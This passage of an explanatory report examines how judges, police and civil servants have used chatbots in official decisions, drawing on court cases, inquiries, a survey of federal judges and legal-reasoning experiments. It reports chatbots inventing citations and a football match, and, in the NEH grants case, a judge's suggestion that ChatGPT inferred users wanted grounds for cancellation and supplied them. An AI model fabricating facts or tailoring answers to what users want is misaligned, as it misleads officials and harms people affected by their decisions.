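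Section IV also contained a false statement about the footage, which the defence wanted excluded from evidence. In that section, Richeri described the footage as "presented and played". Zacchino noted in a footnote that nobody had played it at the trial, and the defence had complained of this on appeal. An appeal court that reviews only stated reasons can correct this error without knowing whether a chatbot invented it or Richeri misremembered. Neither court used the error as a ground for its decision, but the new panel could, since it has to decide the complaints about the evidence.

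El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* describes a prosecution in Cali, Colombia, for sexual offences against a child under 14. Before the trial had ended, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file, with signs of AI use, an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. Colombia's Supreme Court overturned a decision of the Cali tribunal and upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. A review of the draft's reasons alone would have missed the problem, which was that someone had produced them before hearing the closing arguments. The same draft from a clerk working without AI would have raised the same suspicion.

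The Chubut high court could accept the Cali result under its own test, because a prejudged trial breaches a constitutional guarantee. The cases differ in what the evidence proved, since the Cali document showed when someone had written the conviction, while the Esquel line showed only that someone had used a chatbot on the text.

Other Argentine judges have also required proof of harm. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports an August ruling by a criminal appeal chamber in Morón, in Buenos Aires province, on a lawyer who had left fragments of a chatbot exchange in an appeal. The chamber held that AI use does not by itself void a document and that the consequences depend on the arguments and on any harm done. This rule is easier to defend for lawyers than for judges, because a lawyer may put forward an argument without believing it, while a judge's reasons are supposed to be the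 judge's own.

### Two American orders with false content

No American court had to choose between reasons and process in the two best-known federal cases, because the written reasons were themselves wrong.

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to him to point out that his opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them and misstated how some cases had ended. He withdrew the opinion the next day. In October he explained in a letter to the Administrative Office of the US Courts that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. This broke the policies of both his chambers and the law school. The draft had gone onto the public docket before the usual checks. Neals had told staff about his ban on generative AI by word of mouth, and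 he now put it in writing.

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers soon asked him to correct the order, which named parties who were not in the case, quoted words that were not in the law and relied on testimony that was not in the record. Wingate replaced it on 23 July. On 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical" and did not mention AI.

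Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October. In his reply, sent through the Administrative Office, Wingate (2025) disclosed that a law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the case docket. He wrote that the clerk had entered no sealed or confidential material. He also wrote that the order was an early draft that should never have been docketed, and that it had skipped several levels of review, including a citation check. He said that he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm facts, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result.

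That distinction is hard to accept for an order that misquoted the law it was blocking. The letter also does not explain how an unreviewed draft was issued in the judge's name. If Wingate had read it and missed the errors, the remedy would be different than if a clerk had posted the wrong file.

Wingate removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it. The court clerk's office kept a copy, and another survives as an exhibit to a motion in the case. He now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it to the final draft. These steps protect well against fabricated citations, but less well against a clerk letting a chatbot choose which arguments matter, since the cases it picks may all be real. They also depend on people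 following them. Both judges already had a review process in 2025, and in both chambers a draft bypassed it.

In 2023 Brazil's National Justice Council, which oversees the country's judges, opened an inquiry into a federal judge who had signed a ruling with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge blamed a staff member's mistake. In India, a trial court in Andhra Pradesh rejected a party's objections by citing four decisions that did not exist. The state's high court let the order stand in January 2026 because it considered the underlying legal principle correct. The Supreme Court took up the case a month later and said a decision based on fake judgments was misconduct, not just an error.

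The Andhra Pradesh high court considered whether the result was legally correct, while the Supreme Court considered the judge's conduct. Chubut's high court separates these questions, leaving legal correctness to appeals and conduct to disciplinary proceedings. This division is workable if the disciplinary process functions, but the October 2025 referral in Richeri's case has produced no known result.

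### Why competent use stays hidden

In each of these cases, someone noticed a visible mistake, usually someone with a strong reason to look, such as a company defending a shareholder lawsuit or a state defending its own law. Even an obvious trace can go unnoticed, as the Esquel line did for more than four months while lawyers on both sides argued about the section of the ruling directly beneath it.

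A lawyer can discover a fabricated citation by searching for the case, but an omission or a subtle slant leaves nothing to look up. Somebody had apparently asked the chatbot in the Esquel case to leave citations out, so section IV contained none to check. Giammalva Bonfigli mentions a public database by the researcher Damien Charlotin, which then listed more than 850 court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, most of them in documents filed by the parties. Nobody could compile a similar list of arguments that judges ignored because of a chatbot.

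The known cases will therefore never include a judge who uses a chatbot, checks every line and deletes the traces, or one who lets the chatbot decide and happens to get a correct answer. Giammalva Bonfigli observes that a document without such traces proves only that its author was tidy. The known cases show how review fails, but we can't use them to estimate what share of AI-assisted rulings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such rulings there are.

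AI use can be high in courts that count it openly. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that the administrative courts of Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026 with AI assistance. These figures cover declared use in one branch of one province's courts, so they are a poor guide to secret use anywhere else, but they do show that a handful of scandals can indicate little about how much courts use AI.

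The bias may grow. As chatbots invent fewer cases and judges learn to delete the covering message, fewer rulings will show signs of chatbot use, even if more judges rely on chatbots for the substance. A fall in reported incidents could reflect safer use, better concealment, or both.

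## How have agencies and police used chatbots in official decisions?

Child protection workers, police and civil servants have used chatbots to draft reports, look up facts and write reasons for decisions. The best-documented cases come from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In most of them, the text went to a manager, court or committee that relied on it without knowing a chatbot had written it. This differs from the judges' cases, where the person who used the chatbot worked in the office that issued the ruling.

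### A report to the Children's Court

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders, and it needed the report to decide whether the child required longer-term protection.

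The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but a later passage listed the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, the state's privacy regulator, concluded in its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) that no human practitioner could reasonably have produced that analysis.

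The worker's team manager had reviewed and approved the report before it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it, found the language odd and the risk assessment weak, and suspected the worker had used ChatGPT. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one, told the people it concerned and notified the regulator. The errors did not change what the department or the court decided about the child.

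The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied typing in personal information. Colleagues remembered the worker demonstrating the tool with clients' names, and the regulator found it more likely than not that the worker had entered names for this report too. The regulator could not check this because ChatGPT keeps the conversation in the user's account, while the employer's logs show only that someone visited the site.

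The department had general policies on technology and privacy but no rules on chatbots, and it had briefed only managers on the risks. It reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. That figure is rough because reviewers often struggled to tell whether a bad passage came from a chatbot or from poor practice, and they occasionally disagreed. They judged that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the first report had. Logs showed that nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 staff had visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

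The regulator decided that guidance was not enough for child protection. It ordered the department to block child protection staff from using fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT and Copilot, until 5 November 2026. The order exempted AI features in common search engines, so staff could still get AI-generated answers there.

### How a chatbot's sentence becomes an official fact

The Victorian report was produced in a way that is probably typical. The official decides which facts to type into the chatbot and what to ask for, and both choices shape the answer. If a worker asks for a paragraph on a family's strengths, the chatbot will write one even if the family has few.

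When an official pastes a chatbot's answer into a court report, readers take it as something the worker observed or concluded, because the report is supposed to contain the worker's own assessment. Another of the suspect Victorian documents described a family home with empty pizza boxes, stained carpets and a "musty odor", in American spelling. A reader would assume that the worker had seen the home. A chatbot asked to describe a messy house would write much the same list, so readers can't tell from the text alone which details came from a visit.

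A manager then signs the report after checking that it is complete and makes sense, relying on the worker for what happened in the home. This is reasonable when the worker wrote from notes. But when a chatbot has filled gaps in the notes, the text still reads well, so the manager's check may miss what the chatbot added. The prompt that would explain any odd passages is in someone's private account.

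Once an official signs a text containing a chatbot's answer, the text has a date, an author and a place in a file. Other officials quote it in their own documents, and each repetition looks like confirmation even though every copy goes back to the same answer. A judge or senior official who later relies on the statement can still question the person who signed it, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

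Officials copied from templates and repeated rumours before chatbots existed, but a colleague can recognise a template or call the source of a rumour. A chatbot's text is harder to recognise because it fits the particular case, and only the official who pasted it vouches for it.

### What an officer saw

The route matters most when the law depends on what the official personally perceived. American courts decide whether police force was justified largely from the perspective of the officer at the scene. In November 2025 a federal judge, Sara Ellis, issued a 223-page opinion on immigration agents' use of force around Chicago, with a two-sentence footnote about ChatGPT. According to *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’* (Lauer, 2025), body-camera footage showed an agent giving the chatbot one brief sentence and several images and asking it to compile the narrative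 for a use-of-force report.

Such a narrative can contain only the perceptions the agent gave in that one sentence. The rest is a guess about what usually happens in such pictures. Ian Adams, a criminologist who advises on AI in policing, told Lauer that this amounts to "begging it to make up facts". The images made the problem worse. Police report-writing software from companies such as Axon works mostly from body-camera audio, because the companies say programs that rely on visuals are not effective enough.

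Ellis wrote that the practice "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". She had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage, but the footnote does not trace any particular false statement to ChatGPT, and agents can write inaccurate reports without it. The people most affected were those on whom the agents had used force. Without the video, they would have had only their own word against a polished official account. The Department of Homeland Security did not respond to Lauer's questions, and it was unclear whether it had any policy on agents' use of AI.

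### The match that never took place

In a case involving a British police force, a chatbot's answer passed through more people. On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. The group acted mainly on the advice of West Midlands Police, who cited disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam a year earlier.

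According to a letter to MPs published by UK Parliament, the force's intelligence manager asked Microsoft Copilot on 5 September when Maccabi had last played in the UK. He or she emailed the result that day to the silver commander, the officer planning the operation. An MP said in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026) that the force was considering AI tools at the time but had not authorised them. Copilot was the source of a false claim that Maccabi had played West Ham United. The silver commander included the match, dated 9 November 2023, in a written report for the safety group's meeting on 24 October.

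The chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), found in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that some material in the force's report had come in an email from an intelligence manager but had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, so the force had not properly validated it.

On 1 December, MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the match. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Another officer had run a Google search on the same question, which may be how the wrong explanation reached Guildford. Someone else in the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in writing on 12 January.

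The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) accepts that Guildford did not mean to mislead MPs, because his staff had not told him where the invented match came from, although others in the force knew by 6 January. The match had gone from a search into a report for the council, but the information about its source was not passed on with it. The committee also criticised Guildford for not finding out between the two hearings.

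There is little evidence that a chatbot got the fans banned. The safety group first heard of the invented match eight days after its decision, and Cooke found that the police's two earlier oral briefings had not contained the written report's errors. The claim that Maccabi had once played West Ham seemed harmless in itself, but it mattered because it showed that nobody had checked the report.

The group's chair had promised that the meeting on 24 October would be "a wholly fresh consideration", so the report was part of the reason the ban stayed in place. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the false claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The committee says that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, included information from an AI search. Cooke's letter, written a month before the committee's account, attributes only the match to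 Copilot.

Several of the worst errors did not depend on AI. The police report said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, when the Dutch commanders' own figure was 1,200, and Guildford later called the number a "professional assumption". The force also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one such incident, in which the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, and officers who already expected the worst of the fans had little reason to check a claim against them, whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

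The force suspended Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. Guildford retired in January, but the police watchdog said his retirement would not end its interest in his actions (IOPC, 2026). In August it announced that he, a senior officer and a staff member were under investigation for possible gross misconduct, and two more senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to help keep it out of the briefings (IOPC, 2026). The investigators may still find that nobody has a case to answer.

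### Asking for reasons

An official can also use a chatbot to produce reasons for a decision they already want to make. Checking the facts then helps little, because they may all be true.

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that funds scholarship. In March 2025, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that President Trump created to cut spending, began looking for grants to cancel. Presidential orders had told agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated its recent grants for links to DEI and similar themes. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, entered short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked as not applicable into ChatGPT.

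Fox's standard prompt began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts. Neither Fox nor his colleague read the grant applications.

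Judge McMahon (2026) recounts in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet under the heading "DEI Rationale" and sent it to the endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the answers. He asked the two DOGE staffers to spare the grants whose rationale showed no link to DEI, but they refused. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters and sent them from an address outside the agency. They typed McDonald's name at the bottom, whereas in the Victoria case a manager had read the document before signing it.

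The termination letters gave none of ChatGPT's reasons. Their standard text cited the agency's priorities and the President's agenda, so scholars who lost grants had no specific reason to rebut and no cause to suspect that a chatbot was involved. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and spared only about 40 of those awarded under President Biden. Because it spared so few, ChatGPT's answers can't have had much effect on which grants it cancelled. Their main effect was probably to fill a column meant for reasons.

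McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted grounds to cancel, and supplied them. That is possible but untested, and the prompt is enough to explain the results, because almost any project about human beings relates "at all" to diversity.

Scholarly associations and individual grantees sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with nothing in them about ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more. In May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The ruling does not bar officials from using chatbots, and Fox would have lacked authority even if he had written every rationale by hand. Part of the case was a class action, so the ruling covers everyone whose grant DOGE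 cancelled, according to the Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs.

KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) reports that a city employee in Bellingham, Washington, asked ChatGPT for help steering a large city contract to a preferred supplier. The records do not suggest that the employee stood to gain. An expert on procurement fraud, quoted in a copy of the story posted online by APTA, a public transport association, called the exchanges a "major red flag" but would not draw a legal conclusion without the full facts. The city opened an independent investigation in January 2026.

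The employee could have biased the contract without a chatbot, but a chatbot can quickly turn a preference into neutral-sounding requirements. A rejected bidder normally sees those requirements but not the prompt that produced them.

### How the cases came to light

Cascade PBS and KNKX, two public broadcasters in the region, found the Bellingham messages by requesting city employees' ChatGPT histories under the state's public records law. They received thousands of pages. Most of the use was more routine. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) lists summarizing court cases and legislation, getting feedback on policy, making scoring grids for contracts and condensing public comments. Some officials had it answer residents' emails, including one from an older person in Bellingham who could not afford the utility bills.

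Officials also send chatbot-written text to other governments. *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work*, an article in Everett's newspaper, The Herald, opens with a letter in which Bellingham's mayor urged a state department to fund a crime victims coordinator for the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. A state official reviewing such a letter takes it as the mayor's own testimony about the applicant.

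Cities had different policies on whether this was allowed, while the state had issued guidance for its own employees, according to OPB's *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025). The reporters concentrated on Everett and Bellingham because they answered the request fastest and most fully, so the focus on these two cities doesn't suggest that they used ChatGPT more than others.

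Courts are better placed than agencies to catch errors in chatbot-written text. Agencies decide far more cases, publish fewer reasons, and often have nobody on the other side with the time and motive to check. In New Jersey and Mississippi, lawyers noticed false quotations in judges' opinions within weeks because they could compare the written opinions with the sources. By contrast, the humanities scholars had only a form letter, and the Maccabi fans had no seat on the safety group. Even in Victoria, where there was a court hearing, an employee of the department that had filed the report noticed the errors.

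The other cases came to light through unusual circumstances: a national row over a football match, a lawsuit by large scholarly associations, a federal judge's review of body-camera footage, and journalists reading chat logs. An ordinary benefit refusal or parking appeal attracts no such scrutiny, so the share of cases that are known is probably even smaller for agencies than for courts.

Once someone investigates, though, an agency has less protection from disclosure than a judge. Chubut's high court treated a judge's choice of software as part of secret deliberation. In the endowment case, McMahon instead applied the American administrative law rule that a reviewing court is entitled to everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, and Fox's spreadsheets were disclosed as a result. His testimony is now on the website of ACLS, one of the associations that sued. Public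 records laws also gave reporters in Washington State access to employees' prompts, access they would not normally have to a judge's prompts.

Both routes depend on a surviving record of the prompts. Fox had saved his results in a spreadsheet, and the two Washington cities could produce their employees' chat histories. The Victorian department had neither kind of record, and the worker's resignation limited what it could ask them.

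## How common is the practice, and how reliable is the help?

Most known cases of officials using chatbots came to light through a mistake, so surveys and experiments are a better guide to how common the practice is and how often the answers are wrong. Most of the US federal judges who answered a random-sample survey in late 2025 had used an AI tool in their work, though few used a general chatbot regularly. In one experiment, two leading models of 2025 applied the law to a complete case file more consistently than federal judges had. There is less evidence on whether officials notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong, and noticing may matter more as the answers improve.

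### What federal judges reported

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey led from Northwestern University. In December 2025, the team emailed a short questionnaire to 502 judges picked at random from a list of 1,738 serving federal judges, from bankruptcy courts up to the courts of appeals, taking the same share of each type of judge. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily.

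Six of the twelve tools were general products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. The other six were legal products such as Westlaw's AI research feature, which can draw on a publisher's collection of real cases. Westlaw's feature was the most widely used, with 38.4 percent of judges using it at least rarely, against 28.6 percent for ChatGPT. According to LawNext, a legal technology news site, 5.4 percent of judges used a legal product daily, against 0.9 percent for general products. Weekly use was 9.8 percent for both. No judge used ChatGPT daily, and only five used it weekly.

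Even the figures for general products are a loose measure of informal use. One judge counted glancing at the Gemini answer above Google search results. Another had asked Copilot about the history of a small country before hearing a talk by one of its jurists. Jaitley and colleagues did not ask whether the court had approved each tool, but some judges mentioned it. One wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools were "basically nil", and another was still waiting for access through a pilot programme. Much of the reported use of general chatbots was therefore probably informal, but the exact share can't be calculated from the survey.

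Judges most often used AI for legal research (30 percent), and 15.5 percent used it to review documents. Among the 110 who answered this question, two used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, five to inform decisions and two to make decisions. The questionnaire did not define "make decisions", and one or two careless ticks would account for the last result, so it is weak evidence that federal judges let software decide cases, which would be alarming. Fifteen judges made a similar mistake, ticking "I don't use AI in my work" just after reporting that they used one of the listed tools. Three of them had reported weekly use.

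Judges may also be starting to use AI for work closer to the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge had used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 39.8 percent said that others in chambers used it for legal research. This is probably an undercount, since several judges wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. The faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi began with an intern and a law clerk, respectively.

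A third of the judges permitted AI in their chambers, and a few of those encouraged it. Another 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. These labels are a poor guide to the actual rules, because chambers with opposite labels may have had nearly the same rule. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use Westlaw's AI for research, while one who "permitted and encouraged" it did not let it write orders or opinions.

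In the survey, 45.5 percent of judges said that court administrators had not provided any training, and 15.7 percent weren't sure. Of those who knew of training, about three quarters had attended. Judges seem willing to learn, and a good part of the problem may be that nobody has clearly offered to teach them.

### What 112 answers can show

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which would put the share of federal judges who had used an AI tool between 53 and 71 percent. But this margin accounts for random sampling error alone, and it is valid only if the judges who replied resemble those who did not.

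In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Daniel Linna, one of the study's leaders, says that a random sample provides "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges. A random sample is better than a survey that anyone can join, which attracts enthusiasts. But 390 of the 502 judges selected did not respond, so the 112 who did may not be representative.

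The 61.6 percent of respondents who had used AI were 69 judges. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply had ever used it, the share in the full sample of 502 would be 14 percent. If all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible, but a moderate difference between the two groups would still change the main finding. If the judges who did not reply were half as likely to have used AI as those who replied, the share would be 38 percent, and it would be wrong to say that most federal judges had used it.

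The direction of the bias is also unclear. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to respond, while others may not have responded because they did not want to reveal that they use it, even in confidence. Four of the 112 responses were just emails from judges saying they did not use AI.

Even if none of the judges who did not respond to the survey had used AI, about one federal judge in seven had used an AI tool at work by the end of 2025, and about one in sixteen had used ChatGPT. That is far more than the handful whose use is publicly known. The survey did not cover state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary, and it is now a year old.

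### Civil servants

The survey of public sector workers by Esnaashari and colleagues comes closest to separating approved from unapproved use. In the seven EU countries it covered, the share of respondents who had used generative AI at work was 46 percentage points higher than the share who said their organisation had adopted it.

This gap could overstate or understate informal use. Some organisations may have approved a tool without all their staff hearing of it, which would make the gap too wide. An employee whose office has adopted Copilot may still paste a case file into a personal ChatGPT account, and the gap does not count that use. To measure informal use, a survey would have to ask which tool people used for each task and whether their office had approved it for that task.

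Counts from single institutions measure something different. The Victorian child protection department's website logs don't record ChatGPT use on personal phones, and the declared figure from Río Negro's courts doesn't show how much the AI contributed to each ruling.

### Giving a model a judge's task

Whether frequent use is a problem depends partly on how good the answers are. The most direct test is to give a model a case that judges have already decided under controlled conditions.

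*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman is badly injured while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

The researchers varied the state where the judge sat, the state where the accident happened, and which of the two people seemed more sympathetic. Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a simple rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska.

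Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same instructions, findings of fact, briefs from both sides and full text of every cited authority. They ran each of the eight versions 25 times, for 200 decisions in all, then repeated the exercise with other models.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
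| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The 52 percent figure is unfair to the judges because 26 of their 29 supposed errors arose under South Dakota's looser standard, where only 22 of 48 chose the expected state. In Wyoming, where the rule was clear, 10 of 13 judges followed it. Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since its text lists several factors and lets a court weigh them.

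Some judges did make mistakes, though. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota cases, the judge reasoned that the two people lived in different states, based on where they lived after the accident rather than when it happened. Other judges may have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, while the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46 percent. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

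The models' results are less ambiguous. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors, even by a strict reading of the law, and newer models have since replaced both. Posner and Saran read GPT-5's explanations and found them clear and accurate, with no invented material. The weaker models failed in odd ways. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 50 percent because it always picked the state where both people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

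The 200 decisions are repeated answers from one model, so they measure its consistency on one problem and shouldn't be counted as decisions by 200 independent judges. A more important limit for informal use is that GPT-5 received both sides' arguments and all the law, selected by people who knew the case. A judge with a consumer chatbot could reproduce these conditions only by uploading the whole file, which most guidance tells judges not to do. The judge in Cartagena typed four short questions, and the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would answer those.

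### How much the wording matters

A model's answer depends on all the text it is given, so a change in the question can change the answer even when the legal issue stays the same. Posner and Saran describe one explanation from other researchers, which is that a model tends to fill in missing context from patterns in its training text, and a small change of wording can alter what it fills in. The model has more to fill in when the user supplies less context.

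Older models were inconsistent on legal questions. Posner and Saran summarise work by Waldon and colleagues, who found that slight rewording often produced markedly different answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented disputes, using identical wording and with the models' randomness set to zero. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

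*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same pair, in which GPT-4o was given an appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The appeal was by a military commander convicted of helping others to commit war crimes. The experiment varied whether the commander was remorseful or defiant, and whether a previous ruling favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o largely followed the previous ruling and ignored the commander's character. When he was remorseful and the ruling favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it all 25 times, while about 40 percent of the judges did.

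Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. It still made no significant distinction between the remorseful commander and the defiant one, and it also stopped following the earlier ruling. Its written reasons still cited precedent in 89 percent of cases, so a judge reading any single answer could not have told that the instruction had weakened the influence of precedent.

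GPT-5 did better on a similar check. *Silicon Formalism* reworded the model's instructions to explain that it was taking part in an experiment and should treat the facts as given, and GPT-5 again followed the law 100 percent of the time. This is good evidence that it is steadier than GPT-4o, at least with a full file. But both sets of instructions were neutral, and real users' questions often aren't. An official may ask why a claim should fail, or describe only the facts that seem important to them.

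False premises can still mislead newer models. Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes an experiment that put questions from the appeal over the TikTok ban to a recent model. The answers were impressive, and one included arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But the model showed a weakness when a question contained an invented holding, a legal conclusion that the cited case never reached. Judges could unintentionally include such errors in their questions, because they sometimes misremember cases and read briefs by lawyers who misstate them.

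### Invented cases

Posner and Saran cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which models gave false answers to between 58 and 88 percent of legal questions. The study tested models that are now several generations out of date and counted false answers of all kinds, so its figures don't show how often today's chatbots invent cases.

Neither Damien Charlotin's count of court cases nor an anecdote from the federal survey gives a rate. In the anecdote, a law clerk finished a memo for her judge and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

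Any single error rate would mislead because chatbots find their answers in different ways. One that searches a legal database before answering will rarely cite a case that doesn't exist, but one that answers from memory may well do so. Jaitley and colleagues point out that access to real cases reduces the risk of fake ones but does less to prevent other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case decided. Those errors take longer to find because the judge has to read the case.

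### Whether people catch the errors

Nearly every defence of informal use depends on officials checking the output. In the most relevant experiment, checking worked fairly well, but under conditions that chatbots seldom provide.

Court reviewers working without AI can miss many errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the debtor never responded and the creditor asked to win automatically. The court's attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers audited 188 granted requests and found that the court should have refused 4 percent outright and reduced the amount in 10 percent, and that 32 percent contained errors the creditor should have corrected first.

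The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marked each requirement as satisfied or not, gave a short explanation, and highlighted the exact quotation or table in the original file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students had the assistant and the rest worked alone.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. When a creditor asked for more than its original complaint allowed, students working alone caught the problem 61 percent of the time and assisted students caught it 94 percent of the time, although there were only 18 such requests. Assisted students usually noticed when the assistant was wrong, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that the unaided students got right. These losses were smaller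 than the gains from following good advice.

The study's design suggests that this result is not evidence that a human reviewer makes chatbots safe. Each recommendation was a yes or no on a narrow factual point, and the evidence was one click away, so checking an answer was quicker than finding one. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier work in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow wrong advice, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence made them less likely to. An ordinary chatbot gives a free-form explanation by default. The participants were also students, and an experienced judge might be better at spotting a bad recommendation or quicker to accept it without checking.

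The evidence that AI summaries help is limited, though many judges regard summarizing as the safest use of chatbots. In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, described by Worledge and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. One likely reason is that a careful reader has to check a summary against the complaint, whereas a highlight takes the reader straight to the text.

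The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from deciding a case, and the people doing it have less at stake. But correcting a legal summary takes much more effort, which gives an official with a heavy caseload a reason to avoid it.

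What judges see first can also influence their decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists several studies of anchoring among judges and jurors, in which a first number or suggestion pulls the final decision towards it. Those studies concern human decision-making in general, so they do not show that a chatbot's draft has the same effect. A draft probably has some effect, however, since it suggests much more than a number does.

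If so, the timing of a judge's question matters. One respondent to the federal survey, who was very concerned about AI, thought it might be useful for proposing other conclusions after chambers had reached its own. The chatbot can then challenge chambers' view without having shaped it. This order also saves the least time, which is probably why people don't usually work that way.

### What better models change

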